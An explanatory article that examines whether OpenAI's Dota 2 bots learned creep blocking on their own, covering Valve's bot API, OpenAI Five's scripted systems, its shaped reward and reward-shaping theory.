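# Do Dota bots invent behaviours such as creep blocking, or only reproduce what was programmed into them?

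## Dota 2, creep blocking and the dispute over what the bots had learned

Dota 2 is an online strategy game from Valve in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI trained bots to play it, meaning programs that play in a person's place. The 1v1 bot of August 2017 controlled one character against a single opponent and beat several of the world's best professionals. OpenAI Five, which controlled a whole team, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

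Experienced players recognised much of what these bots did, including creep blocking, in which a player slows down their own side's soldiers so that the first fight takes place closer to home. Within days of the 1v1 bot's debut, people disagreed about where such manoeuvres had come from. OpenAI said the bot had taught itself the game, while some reporters wrote that techniques had been hard-coded. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, asked the question more generally in an interview for The Verge's *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games* (2017): "how does complexity get into the model? Where does it come from?"

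### The parts of the game that matter

Each player controls a hero, a character with its own attacks and spells. Smerity's *What to pay attention to in the OpenAI Five Benchmark* summarises the other basics for readers new to the game. The game has a single map, and three main paths, called lanes, run across it from one base to the other. Every 30 seconds, new creeps set off down each lane. A team wins when it destroys the ancient, the central building of the enemy base, or when the other team surrenders.

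A creep is a small soldier, controlled by the game rather than by either player, that walks down its lane towards the enemy base and fights whatever it meets. Towers guard each lane at intervals and fire on enemies within range, so a hero is fairly safe near its own tower and in danger near the enemy's.

Creeps are also the main source of income early in the game. Only the hero that lands the killing blow, called a last hit, gets a creep's gold, according to Malmö University's *Strategy tips for building your Dota 2 bot*. Last hits take timing, because the creeps are also damaging each other and a blow that comes a moment early or late earns nothing. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the theoretical maximum as 101 last hits in ten minutes; the 1v1 bot was on course for about 97.

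Dot Esports described the 1v1 exhibition games of August 2017 as "mid-only Shadow Fiend mirror matches", in which both players used the hero Shadow Fiend and fought only in the middle lane. A player wins in this format by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying the opponent's tower. Almost all the action therefore happens around the spot where the two groups of creeps meet, and a player who can move that spot has an advantage before the fighting starts.

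### How a creep block works

The two opposing waves of creeps set out together, walk at the same speed and, if left alone, meet at about the same place each time. A player can change where they meet by blocking the first wave with the hero, because creeps cannot walk through a hero. Soon after the wave leaves the base, the player moves the hero into its path, turns, and walks ahead of it in the same direction, stopping repeatedly. Sportskeeda's *Creep blocking 101* describes the technique as constant repositioning, so that the first creep of the wave keeps running into the hero.

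Creep blocking is hard because a creep tries to walk around anything in its way. In *How do I slow down the creep wave in Dota 2*, challen (2012) asked why the creeps would not stay caught behind the hero, and the answer was to keep taking small steps left and right. Done well, this keeps the leading creeps on the path, where they obstruct the ones behind them. A step too far to one side opens a gap and ruins the block, which is why it is easier with large or slow heroes.

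If the block delays the wave by *d* seconds while the enemy wave keeps advancing, the meeting place shifts towards the blocker's tower by half the distance that a creep walks in *d* seconds.

That shift lets the hero collect last hits with a tower close behind it, while the opponent has to come further forward to do the same. The middle lane also has a slope. According to DOTAFire's *full dense goos guide to mid lane*, a good block brings the fight onto the blocker's side of the slope, where a ranged opponent attacking uphill misses a quarter of the time. Shadow Fiend attacks from range, so the penalty applied in the 1v1 bot's games. Fragster's *How to Win the Mid Lane in Dota 2* calls learning to block the first wave properly "crucial" for anyone who plays the middle lane.

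Blocking does not always help; its value depends on the lane, the version of the game and what the opponent does. If both players delay their creeps equally, the creeps meet where they would have met without blocking. Esports Tales' *Creep blocking the 7.07 offlane* examined the side lanes in a later version of the game and found that a team could hurt itself by blocking in its safer lane when the opponent did not block, because the creeps then met within range of the team's own tower, where most players find last hits harder at the start.

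The game has no button for creep blocking, so a player has to combine ordinary steps and stops. The manoeuvre earns no gold and does no damage to the enemy while it lasts, and its benefit arrives only once the waves have met. A bot that starts with random movements therefore has to connect side-stepping with a slightly easier fight afterwards. Players of the original Dota were writing instructions for creep blocking by 2007, so no bot of 2017 could have been the first to do it.

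### Policies, rewards and self-play

A bot's behaviour is scripted when programmers write the rules for it. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan gave the example of a bot that finishes the game *Pokemon Red* in record time without having learned anything, because it follows a flowchart that a human designed.

A learning bot has a policy instead. This is a function, here a neural network, that turns what the bot observes into probabilities over actions: so much for a step to the left, so much for an attack on a given creep. At the start of training the choices are close to random. Reinforcement learning improves them by trial and error. The designers define a reward, a number that the training program computes from events in the game, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more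 reward become more probable. The algorithm takes account of later reward as well as immediate reward, usually with a discount for delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. Because γ is close to 1, a benefit that arrives many steps later still counts towards the value of the action that caused it. If γ were much smaller, the better position gained from a creep block would add little to the value of the hero's first step in front of the wave.

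Whether a bot invented a behaviour depends largely on which events were rewarded. A sparse reward depends only on winning or losing. A shaped reward also counts intermediate results such as gold or kills, so the algorithm can learn from them long before the bot can win a game. Irpan called shaping "one of the big ways to add domain knowledge", because the designers reward what they already expect to be useful. A behaviour-specific reward goes further and is given for one particular manoeuvre.

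In self-play, the policy trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The designers don't need to supply human games or human opponents, but they still have to supply a reward.

### What OpenAI and the press claimed in August 2017

The dispute began with a sentence in *Dota 2*, OpenAI's announcement of 11 August 2017, which said the bot "learned the game from scratch by self-play". OpenAI added that it had used neither imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human play, nor tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, as chess programs do. It credited self-play alone with the bot's ability to predict where other players would move, to improvise, and to influence "the other player's allied units", meaning the opponent's creeps. The announcement did not mention creep blocking, which players do to their own creeps.

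Jakub Pachocki, a researcher at OpenAI, made a broader claim. A forum post from the time, *OpenAI Bot Remains Undefeated against World's Greatest Dota 2 Players*, quotes him as saying that "we didn't hard-code in any strategy" and that the bot had not learned from human experts. A forum post is a weak source for exact wording, but the remark fits the tone of the announcement.

Writing the day after the match, Irpan did not dispute the claim but listed what OpenAI had yet to disclose: how the bot received the state of the game, which actions it could take, how OpenAI had defined the reward, which algorithm it had used and how much computing power the "two weeks" of training had required. He guessed that the bot used Valve's programming interface, the bot API, and that its reward was shaped. OpenAI confirmed the first guess within days, and confirmed the second by describing rewards for health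 and last hits as well as for winning.

Brockman's answers to The Verge, published on 14 August, were more specific than the announcement. He confirmed that the bot used the bot API and that OpenAI had hard-coded certain techniques "in the agent", including the choice of items. This is hard to reconcile with Pachocki's remark, unless buying items does not count as strategy. The Verge also reported that OpenAI had taught the bot certain strategies through reinforcement learning, giving creep block as its one example. It concluded, "Basically, it did get a little coaching", but it credited the bot with working out a feint for itself, in which it starts an attack and cancels it at the last moment, so that the opponent dodges nothing.

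The Verge also interviewed two sceptics, neither of whom claimed, in the quotes it published, that anyone had scripted the creep block. Andreas Theodorou, a games AI researcher at the University of Bath, argued that the API gave the bot exact distances, which a human has to judge by eye. He also thought the bot inflexible, since players who had watched it soon beat it with offbeat tactics. That is a fair criticism of its skill, but it does not show whether its behaviour was scripted or learned, because both kinds of bot can fail in unfamiliar situations. The AI researcher Denny Britz, who had written a popular blog post about the match, thought the technical contribution unclear until OpenAI published a paper.

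The story changed when other outlets retold it. Andy Chalk, in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot*, cited The Verge and wrote that access to the bot API gave the AI information such as the distance between characters, "as well as hard-coded player 'techniques.'" The Verge had described the techniques as part of OpenAI's agent, but Chalk presented them as part of Valve's API. He also left out the creep block, which The Verge had attributed to reinforcement learning. Chalk did report that the bot had "learned primarily through experience", but a reader of his article could reasonably conclude that Valve had supplied ready-made moves.

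In a fuller account published on 16 August, OpenAI now described its approach as small amounts of "coaching" combined with self-play, and disclosed in one sentence that it had trained the opening creep block separately.

### What Valve's bot API supplies

Anyone can check PC Gamer's account against Valve's bot API, which the company made public so that players could write and share their own bots. Valve Developer Community's *Dota Bot Scripting* lists the API's functions.

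A script that uses the API runs on the game's server. It reads the game state directly, without interpreting an image of the screen, and sends orders to units. It cannot query units hidden from its team or give orders to units outside its control. No player controls lane creeps, so a script cannot order them to slow down. It can only put the hero in their way, as a person would.

Each order is a small action, and none performs a creep block. The hero can move to a point, follow a path or another unit, attack, use an ability or an item, pick something up, or wait. One movement order is identical to a player's right-click, and another order clears any pending actions and stops the hero. Other commands buy and sell items, direct the courier that delivers them, or post a chat message.

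The API does supply information that would help a programmer script a creep block. It returns the position and velocity of nearby lane creeps, the radius that the game uses for collisions, and a forecast of where a unit will be some seconds from now. A script could use these to repeatedly find the leading creep, predict its path and step in front of it. Theodorou was also right about distances, since a single function returns the distance between any two units. A few functions come closer to expertise, such as those that estimate how much damage a hero could do to a target or find the spot where a spell would hit the most enemies, but the bot still has to decide what to do with the numbers they return.

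The default bots that Valve supplies with the game do contain hard-coded techniques. Their code, written in C++, works on three levels. Team-level code sets general priorities, such as which lane to push. Each bot then scores a list of modes, including laning, farming, retreating and attacking, and the highest-scoring mode determines its individual orders. According to Valve's *Product Update* of October 2012, for example, programmers made ranged heroes slightly more aggressive when laning and had one hero's bot follow a successful binding shot with a powerful arrow more often. The documentation does not specify whether the laning mode blocks creeps.

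Whether a custom bot inherits any of this depends on how its programmer connects it. If the programmer supplies a general function called Think(), the game calls that function on every frame in place of the normal bot code. Valve's team and mode levels then stop running, though the game still applies its difficulty settings and estimates damage. A programmer can also replace only part of the default code and leave the rest active. For instance, if only the code for buying items is replaced, Valve's code still controls how the bot moves.

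A default behaviour could in principle appear in a custom bot, but it is an unlikely source of OpenAI's creep block. OpenAI said the 1v1 bot chose its own movements, attacks and uses of items, so Valve's laning code would have had little effect on its play. OpenAI also found that the built-in bots "don't work well on 1v1". The hard-coded parts of the 1v1 bot were OpenAI's own work, so The Verge's wording is correct on this point and PC Gamer's is not.

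### How a behaviour can get into a bot

With Valve's API out of the running, five routes remain by which a bot could come to block creeps.

- Code: a programmer writes rules that carry out the block, and the policy plays no part in it.
- A behaviour-specific reward: the training program pays the bot for blocking as such, and the policy works out the footwork.
- A shaped reward and the training conditions: nobody pays for blocking, but the designers pay for things that a good block tends to bring, such as last hits, and they choose the hero, the opponents and the situations in which the bot practises.
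- Human data: the policy copies recordings of people who block. OpenAI had the material, a collection of 5.8 million expert games that it was considering for five-a-side play. In June 2018, however, OpenAI stated that neither the 1v1 bot nor OpenAI Five had started from human replays.
- Selection through self-play: a policy that happens to delay its creeps does slightly better against copies of itself, and training makes the delay more frequent and more skilful.

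These routes can combine, and self-play always depends on a reward and conditions that somebody chose. That is one reason to distinguish "learned" from "emergent". Creep blocking is learned if training produced it and no programmer wrote out the steps. It is also emergent if no reward was given specifically for it. A bot that earns points for every second it holds up its creeps will learn to block, but that behaviour is not emergent because it was rewarded directly.

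OpenAI could therefore truthfully describe the 1v1 bot's creep block as learned, and The Verge was also right to describe it as taught. But the block was trained separately, so it does not fit the stronger description "from scratch by self-play". The later bots may be different. According to The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), researchers had to teach the 1v1 bot to creep block, whereas its successors picked it up on their own. If so, both generations learned the manoeuvre, but it was emergent only in the later one, and only if the later bots were not rewarded specifically for it.

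## What was hand-written in OpenAI's bots

Hand-written code is the easiest of the five routes to check, because OpenAI published which decisions it had scripted. In both generations of bot, the scripts mostly handled shopping and deliveries, while the policy moved the hero, attacked and cast spells. During training, OpenAI handed some decisions to the policy and returned others to the scripts. Some of the behaviour that spectators noticed came from script and policy together.

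### The 1v1 bot

The hard-coded item choice that Brockman mentioned to The Verge was a whitelist of item builds. An item build is a planned sequence for spending a hero's gold on items that make the hero stronger. OpenAI approved a few dozen builds and picked one for the bot's matches. The policy learned to fight with the items in whichever build it was given, but it could not create its own build.

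The bot lost a game because of this limitation on 7 August 2017. The professional player Pajkatt lost to it twice, then won after buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. In Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), an interview with two of the developers, Brockman said that the bot was very good at calculating who would win a fight, but that an early wand had never come up in its training.

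OpenAI responded by adding the early wand to the whitelist. Szymon Sidor, a research scientist on the project, said the training program would now sometimes pick this build, so the bot would play both with it and against it. The policy learned how to play these games from training, without anyone writing a rule for saving up charges or for avoiding an opponent who had them. Brockman saw this as typical of machine learning, which he said makes "the leverage of human programmers go way up".

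Two days later, the developers added a cruder piece of code. A few hours before a match against Arteezy, one of the world's top players, they noticed that their newest bot took needless damage during the first wave of creeps but played superbly afterwards. They wrote a program that ran Monday's bot for the first wave and then switched to the new one. The combined bot won, and so did the new bot on its own after three more hours of training. Both bots had learned how to play, and the hand-written rule only determined which one was in control. The creep block was trained separately and came from another model, which by Brockman's account began by copying human replays.

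### Four scripted systems in OpenAI Five

OpenAI's technical paper contains the fullest inventory for the later system. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list four systems that still ran on hand-written rules when OpenAI Five beat the world champions:

- Ability builds: a hero has four spells, and the player chooses which to improve as the hero gains levels. In matches, each of OpenAI Five's heroes followed a fixed schedule, with one spell for level 1, another for level 2 and so on.
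- Item purchasing: the script kept each hero stocked with a set of consumables, which are items that work once, such as healing items. It replaced each one after use and stopped buying them after a certain time in the game. It bought all other items in a fixed order.
- Item swap: a hero can use six items at a time and carry up to three more in a backpack, where they have no effect. A rule of thumb kept roughly the most valuable items in the six active slots.
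- Courier control: the courier is a unit that cannot fight but carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. A state machine controlled it, meaning a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and has rules for moving between them.

In training, OpenAI varied the item and ability schedules at random, so that the policy would not depend on a single sequence.

Much of this code was older than OpenAI Five. OpenAI had written the item and ability schedules for its scripted baseline, a fully hand-written bot built for comparison, and took the courier logic from the same bot. Synced's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) therefore overstated the change when it reported that the team had abandoned its rule-based code entirely in favour of reinforcement learning.

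The schedules drew on human knowledge of the game, and in the paper OpenAI thanks a player called Tortedelini for guides and builds. The developers also adjusted the purchases to suit the bots. In April 2019, during the four days when the public could play against OpenAI Five (OpenAI, 2019), a team member called nadipity explained on Reddit that the team had tried different scripted purchases and compared how often the bots won with each.

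None of the four systems moves a hero, so they could not have carried out a creep block. Berner and colleagues say their list includes every scripted action that remained, which is strong evidence that the final OpenAI Five had no scripted creep block.

Scripts could still influence how the policy played. Until August 2018, OpenAI Five's matches used a special rule that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. The scripted couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the bots' style of constant pressure to these extra couriers. The policy learned to keep attacking without being programmed to, in games where the courier script and the special rule made that worthwhile.

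OpenAI also hand-wrote a program for the draft, the stage before a game when the teams take turns picking heroes. The policy had trained only with randomly chosen heroes and had never learned to pick them. But the network had learned to estimate the probability of winning from any position, including the first moments of a game. The developers computed this estimate for every possible pair of line-ups, about 4.9 million with the final pool of 17 heroes. The drafting program then searched through the possible sequences of picks and chose the hero that gave the team the highest estimated chance of winning if the opponents replied as well as they could.

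### Limits on what the policy could choose

Programmers also restricted the policy's options. For many actions, they wrote a filter that tested whether the action was possible at that moment. A filter might check whether a valid target was nearby or whether a spell was still recharging. The policy then chose from the actions that passed. OpenAI Five could have up to 30 kinds of action available at once, but averaged 8.1 in its two games against OG, the world champions.

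Each kind of action could still have many versions, because the policy also had to choose a target, a position or a delay. Counting all the combinations, Berner and colleagues found that a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 options on average, depending on the hero. The filters removed impossible actions but did not rank the remaining ones. The filters described in the paper only test whether an action would work, though an expert could use one to enforce a tactic, for instance by forbidding retreat.

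Moving was one of the actions always available to the policy. To move, it selected a point on a nine-by-nine grid centred on the hero, and it could choose again 7.5 times a second. A ten-second creep block would therefore involve about 75 decisions, any of which could let the creeps past.

Most of the information that the policy received came straight from the game, but OpenAI's programmers also wrote rules to estimate a few facts that the game does not display directly, such as how many creeps were attacking a given unit. These estimates reduced what the policy had to work out, but it still chose how to respond.

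### Decisions that changed hands

OpenAI first let the policy control a small set of actions, then gradually added more. According to Berner and colleagues, each addition raised the level the bots could eventually reach but took engineering work and could disrupt training. The policy might do badly with a new action at first, quickly learn never to use it, and so miss the rare situations in which it helped.

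Until December 2018, a script decided when OpenAI's bots used buyback, which lets a player pay gold to bring a dead hero back at once instead of waiting. When the developers first gave this decision to the policy, it made worse choices than the script had. This also harmed the rest of the policy's play, because it was adapting to training games in which both teams misused buyback.

The developers solved this by annealing, or introducing the change gradually. They slowly raised the share of training games in which the policy controlled buyback, from none to all. Meanwhile they tracked the bots' TrueSkill, a rating based on game results, much like Elo in chess. If the rating fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly.

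Four months later, the bots surprised spectators by buying heroes back early in a game against OG. Player.One quoted Brockman as saying that this happened "all the time" in test games, and that the humans laughed and then lost. By then the policy made buyback decisions, whereas in August 2018 a script had made them, but spectators could not have seen the difference. The later buybacks may still have had some scripted support, since the paper includes thanks to Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy", presumably a rule for keeping enough gold in reserve.

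Item swapping moved from a script to the learned policy and back again. In the Reddit session that nadipity opened, the developer suchenzang said that the policy had learned to swap items reasonably well, but no better than the script. In the weeks before the OG match, training became unstable, and the team suspected that recently added actions were the cause. They undid many changes and resumed from an earlier saved copy of the policy that did not include the learned item swapping, so the script took over again. They also suspected that their implementation of item swapping had interfered with learning.

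Another developer, FakePsyho, listed item swapping among the things that were unexpectedly hard for the bots. He added that it was often difficult to tell whether a task was hard for the AI or whether "humans did something wrong". His caution is reasonable, since suchenzang's account suggests that the policy had handled swapping well enough before the rollback.

The policy might have been able to learn some of the decisions that were still scripted in April 2019. FakePsyho said that learned item builds had shown promise in experiments, but that the team ran out of time to use them against OG. According to the paper, OpenAI expected the bots to improve if the policy took over all four remaining scripted systems, but saw no need for this once the bots had reached superhuman level.

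### Wards: one behaviour with two origins

Wards are harder to classify. A ward is an item that a player places on the ground to reveal the surrounding area to their team. Good players put wards where enemies are likely to pass. OpenAI Five's early match rules prohibited wards, but OpenAI lifted the ban in July 2018.

At first, the bots often placed wards in the direction the hero was walking. OpenAI (2018) suspected the network's design, because a single output determined both where to move and where to place a ward. Heroes move far more often than they place wards, so training had probably shaped this output mainly for movement. The developers split the output into two identical copies that could then learn separately. Even so, after the August matches, Synced reported that the bots tended to waste wards on areas they could already see.

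In the April 2019 Reddit session, a player asked why the bots sometimes placed four wards in the same spot. Suchenzang replied that behaviours like this were "learned", and suggested that the bots were clearing space for more valuable items. nadipity pointed out that the bots' purchases of consumables, including wards, followed a script. The two answers are compatible because nadipity was describing how the bots bought wards and Suchenzang how they placed them.

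| Step | What determined it |
|---|---|
| Buying a ward | Purchasing script |
| Choosing which hero buys it | Purchasing script, using a learned prediction |
| Bringing it to the hero | Courier script |
| Keeping it in an active slot or the backpack | Item-swap script |
| Ruling out placement when it is impossible | Action filter |
| Choosing when and where to place it | Policy |

The purchasing script could buy wards that were of little use to the hero at that moment. They took up slots, and the policy could not move them to the backpack, because another script handled that, but it could place them on the ground. If an empty slot was more useful than a well-placed ward, training would favour getting rid of wards quickly, wherever the hero was. On this account, nobody programmed the bots to put four wards in one place, but they might never have done it without the purchasing script.

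The choice of which hero bought wards also combined scripted and learned decisions. Human teams usually leave wards to their poorest heroes so that the richer ones can spend their gold on stronger equipment. OpenAI's script followed this custom by assigning wards to the heroes predicted to be poorest at the end of the game. A small additional network used the policy network's internal state to predict each hero's final wealth rank within the team, from first to fifth.

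This predictor learned from 30-second segments of play, but only the last segment of a game showed the final ranking. For every earlier segment, the training program used the predictor's own estimate at the end of the segment as the correct answer. Over many rounds of training, information about the final ranking could then spread back to earlier segments. Berner and colleagues also prevented this training from altering the rest of the network, so learning to predict wealth affected how the heroes played indirectly, through the script that used the predictions to decide who received the wards.

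Suchenzang offered the explanation for the four wards only as a theory. FakePsyho called warding "one of those weird mysteries" and was fairly sure the bots had warded better in August 2018. An undetected bug could also have been responsible. The split between scripted and learned behaviour is better established, because the developers' comments agree with the paper. The policy chose where to place the wards, and the paper lists no reward for placing them. The pile of wards was therefore emergent by the definition used for creep blocking, though it probably did little to help the team.

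### How the scripted baseline compares

Rafal Józefowicz spent about three months working on OpenAI's scripted baseline, a bot with hand-written rules for tasks such as buying items, getting last hits and attacking towers. Brockman told Y Combinator that Józefowicz had played only three or four games of Dota but had watched more than 1,000 hours of it. When Józefowicz could no longer improve the bot much, his colleagues tried reinforcement learning. Sidor recalled that the learning bot was beating the scripted one after one or two weeks of work.

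In the 1v1 game, the baseline got 70 last hits in ten minutes with no opponent in its lane, about 69% of the maximum of 101. The learned bot got about 97, or 96%, but OpenAI extrapolated that figure because the bot destroyed the enemy tower before the ten minutes were up.

OpenAI later rated its five-hero bots on a TrueSkill scale where 0 meant random play. A hand-written bot scored around 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. On this scale, a side rated about 8.3 points higher than its opponent won roughly 80% of games. The gap between these two bots was about 18 times that large.

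These scores do not measure the script against human players. Berner and colleagues wrote in their paper that the script could defeat beginners but not amateurs, while Synced reported that it could beat amateurs. The paper is the better source, and its account is consistent with OpenAI's 2017 remark that the script still lost to "reasonable humans".

The gap is still far too large for the policy to have been replaying the baseline's rules, since a bot that did so would have scored about as well as the baseline. Better item purchases are also unlikely to explain the gap, because OpenAI Five took its item schedules and courier logic from the baseline. OpenAI may have improved these later, but most of the difference must come from what the policy controlled: where the heroes went, whom they attacked and when they used their spells.

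A high score does not show where a particular manoeuvre came from. Better timing, without any new tactic, could account for many of the extra last hits. The combined bot that beat Arteezy used an older policy for the first wave, which could not be inferred from its wins. Creep blocking would have been just as hard to detect in the results. When OpenAI updated the separate creep-block model that week, the 1v1 bot's TrueSkill rose by one point.

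## What the rewards and training conditions supplied

None of OpenAI Five's scripts moved a hero, but its designers influenced where the heroes went by deciding which events earned the policy a reward, which situations it practised in and what information it received. Each of these choices can make a manoeuvre more likely without anyone writing a rule for it.

### Three ways to reward a manoeuvre

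Designers who want a bot to block creeps can reward the block directly, as OpenAI did in 2017 with its "creep block" reward. If they reward every second of delay, the policy will learn to delay the wave even where this is harmful, such as in a side lane where the creeps then meet under the bot's own tower.

Developers can also reward the usual results of a good block, such as last hits. Blocking then earns a reward only when it leads to those results, and the policy may find another way to get them.

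Designers can instead reward only victory, in which case training favours creep blocking only if it raises the chance of winning. But each of OpenAI Five's heroes made about 20,000 decisions in a game, and a single reward at the end has to cover them all. Researchers call working out which decisions deserve the credit the credit assignment problem, and it is the main reason for rewarding intermediate results as well.

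Creep blocking would be emergent whether a policy learned it from rewards for last hits or only from rewards for winning, but rewards for last hits make it much easier to discover.

### OpenAI Five's reward

OpenAI wanted a policy that would win as often as possible against professionals, but it trained OpenAI Five on a shaped reward. Berner and colleagues write that the team built this reward once, at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and later made only small changes. The team rewarded things that players generally agree are good.

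The main entries are below. The last column is an estimate of how a good creep block would affect each one, based on how the manoeuvre works.

| Event | Reward | Recipient | Likely effect of a good block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team | Slightly more likely |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero | More, through last hits |
| Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | Hero | More, because the hero can stay near the fight |
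| Last hit | −0.16 | Hero | More last hits, with a positive total for each |
| Deny (killing one's own creep so that the opponent gains less) | 0.15 | Hero | Possibly more |
| Change in health, as a share of the maximum | 2 | Hero | Less damage taken |
| Dying | −1 | Hero | Less likely |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero | Possibly more likely |
| Destroying the first tower in a lane | 2.25 | Team | Slightly more likely |
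| Destroying a barracks, a building inside the enemy base | 6 | Team | Remote |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team | None |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Hero | None |

The rewards for last hits and kills are negative because both also bring gold and experience, which earn separate rewards, and the designers thought the total was too high. After the deduction, a last hit is still worth about 0.4 in total.

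None of the rewards is specifically for creep blocking, and none depends directly on how long a wave takes to arrive or where the creeps meet. A block increases the reward mostly through gold, experience and health, after the waves have met.

The health entry favours caution. The lower half of a hero's health accounts for about 72% of the health reward, so a hero loses much more reward falling from half health to zero than from full health to half. A hero that fights close to its own tower can retreat easily, so it is less exposed to the larger losses.

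OpenAI processed these rewards in three further steps, and each affected how much a creep block was worth. In one, the training program subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own. OpenAI did this to stop the two sides from finding situations that rewarded both. As a result, a hero also gained when its opponent missed a last hit.

Another step reduces every reward except the one for winning or losing as the game goes on, multiplying it by

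0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. A last hit in the first wave counts almost in full, while the same reward counts 60% after ten minutes and about 22% after thirty. Heroes become much stronger during a game and can eventually kill many creeps at a stroke, so without this correction the late game would have dominated the learning. The designers thus deliberately gave more weight to the opening minutes, which is when players block creeps.

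The remaining step divides rewards within the team. If a hero has earned ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ (tau) is a setting called team spirit. At 0, each hero keeps what it earns, and at 1 all five share equally. Suppose a block brings a hero one extra last hit, worth 0.4, and costs an enemy hero one. At a team spirit of 0, the blocker gains 0.4 for its own last hit and 0.08 from the fall in the enemies' average, or 0.48 altogether. At a team spirit of 1, it gains only 0.16, and so does each of its teammates.

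OpenAI raised team spirit, the degree to which heroes share rewards, from 0.3 to 1 while it trained OpenAI Five. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that a value of 0 gave the fastest progress at the very start, but intermediate values soon overtook it. Their explanation is that heroes first need a clear signal about their own technique, and sharing rewards blurs that signal. Creep blocking is an individual skill, so the early setting suited it.

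### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A policy rewarded for intermediate results may learn to collect those rewards and neglect the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published in 1998, in which a learning program had to ride a bicycle to a target. They rewarded the program for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

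In Klassen's example, each step loses the rider 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designers add 3 points for every step forward. A step forward and a step back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so the rider can keep collecting points without ever reaching the goal. If the designers also deduct 3 points for every step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before they added the bonus.

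Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designers assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s of the game, to express how promising that state is. Whenever the game moves from a state s to a state s′, they add the following to the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is again the discount on later rewards. Reaching a more promising state earns a bonus, and falling back costs a corresponding amount.

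To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the bonuses over a whole game, discounting each one by its distance in time:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first bonus contains γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, contains −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later step. If the potential is zero once the game is over, only the term for the starting state remains. The policy can't change the starting state, so the bonuses shift every policy's total by the same amount. They therefore don't change which policy is best or how the others rank.

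Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designers know nothing about how the game responds to actions, no other bonus that depends on states and actions in this way is certain to preserve the best policy.

If OpenAI had used potential-based reward shaping, creep blocking could have been part of the best policy only if it helped to win. Shaping might still have affected which tactics the bots learned, because the theorem concerns the best possible policy and real training stops short of it.

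Berner and colleagues say they modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees "do not apply here". They don't list the reasons, but several are visible in the reward. A hero keeps its reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold. Under the formula of Ng and colleagues, a hero whose potential Φ stayed constant would lose (1 − γ)Φ at every step, where γ is the discount factor, and would give back the rest when the game ended. OpenAI's bots gave nothing back, so a policy could raise its score by collecting more gold in games it was going to win or lose anyway.

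The time weighting also departs from potential-based shaping. The health entry most resembles a potential, because a hero loses reward when hurt and regains it when healed. But the penalty for losing health in the fifth minute is nearly three times the reward for recovering the same amount in the twenty-fifth, so the two don't cancel.

OpenAI found an improvement to the bots that training had missed. While investigating a fault, a developer set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered version won about 55% of its games against the original. Random changes to the same parameters always made the bots worse. Berner and colleagues believe that training missed the improvement because the change raised the chance of winning but left the shaped reward roughly the same.

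A reward can also contain mistakes. OpenAI discovered that a bug had been heavily penalising its bots for reaching level 25, and that they had beaten amateur teams despite it. If the bots learned to avoid reaching that level, the reward caused that behaviour even though nobody intended it.

### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI twice trained a bot without the shaped reward, which is the most direct way to find out how much that reward contributed. Both bots became reasonably good.

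In the earlier experiment, OpenAI trained a 1v1 bot with a reward based only on winning or losing, using 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors. The bot learned about ten times more slowly than usual, and its progress partly stalled midway, whereas learning curves for shaped rewards normally rose smoothly. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, which OpenAI equated with semi-professional players. OpenAI's best 1v1 bot, trained with a shaped reward, reached 90.

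This shows that a policy can learn a good deal of Dota from match results alone. The 20-point gap is harder to interpret, because OpenAI compared a single experiment with its best bot and did not say whether the two had equal training. OpenAI also did not report whether the bot with the sparse reward blocked creeps.

In the April 2019 question session, nadipity said the team had not yet tried a sparse reward with five heroes. The idea appealed to nadipity because the bots might find ways to win that differ from how a game typically goes. A shaped reward makes this less likely because it steers the policy towards things people already value.

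Berner and colleagues later ran the five-hero experiment on a small scale. They removed the intermediate rewards and also had to lengthen the horizon, a measure of how far ahead rewards count:

H = T / (1 − γ)

In this formula, T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. The comparison run had a horizon of 180 seconds. With that horizon, the reward for winning a 45-minute game would be discounted to less than a millionth of its value in the opening minute, so a policy with no other reward would learn almost nothing about its opening moves. The sparse run therefore used a horizon of one hour, which preserves nearly half the value.

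The sparse run reached a TrueSkill of 155, on a scale where a hand-written bot scored about 100. The 1v1 bots were rated on a separate scale, so the two sparse runs' scores cannot be compared. The policy consistently beat the hand-written bot, which surprised the researchers, but it needed far more games than the comparison run to reach a given level. The sparse and comparison runs differed in two settings, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the reward.

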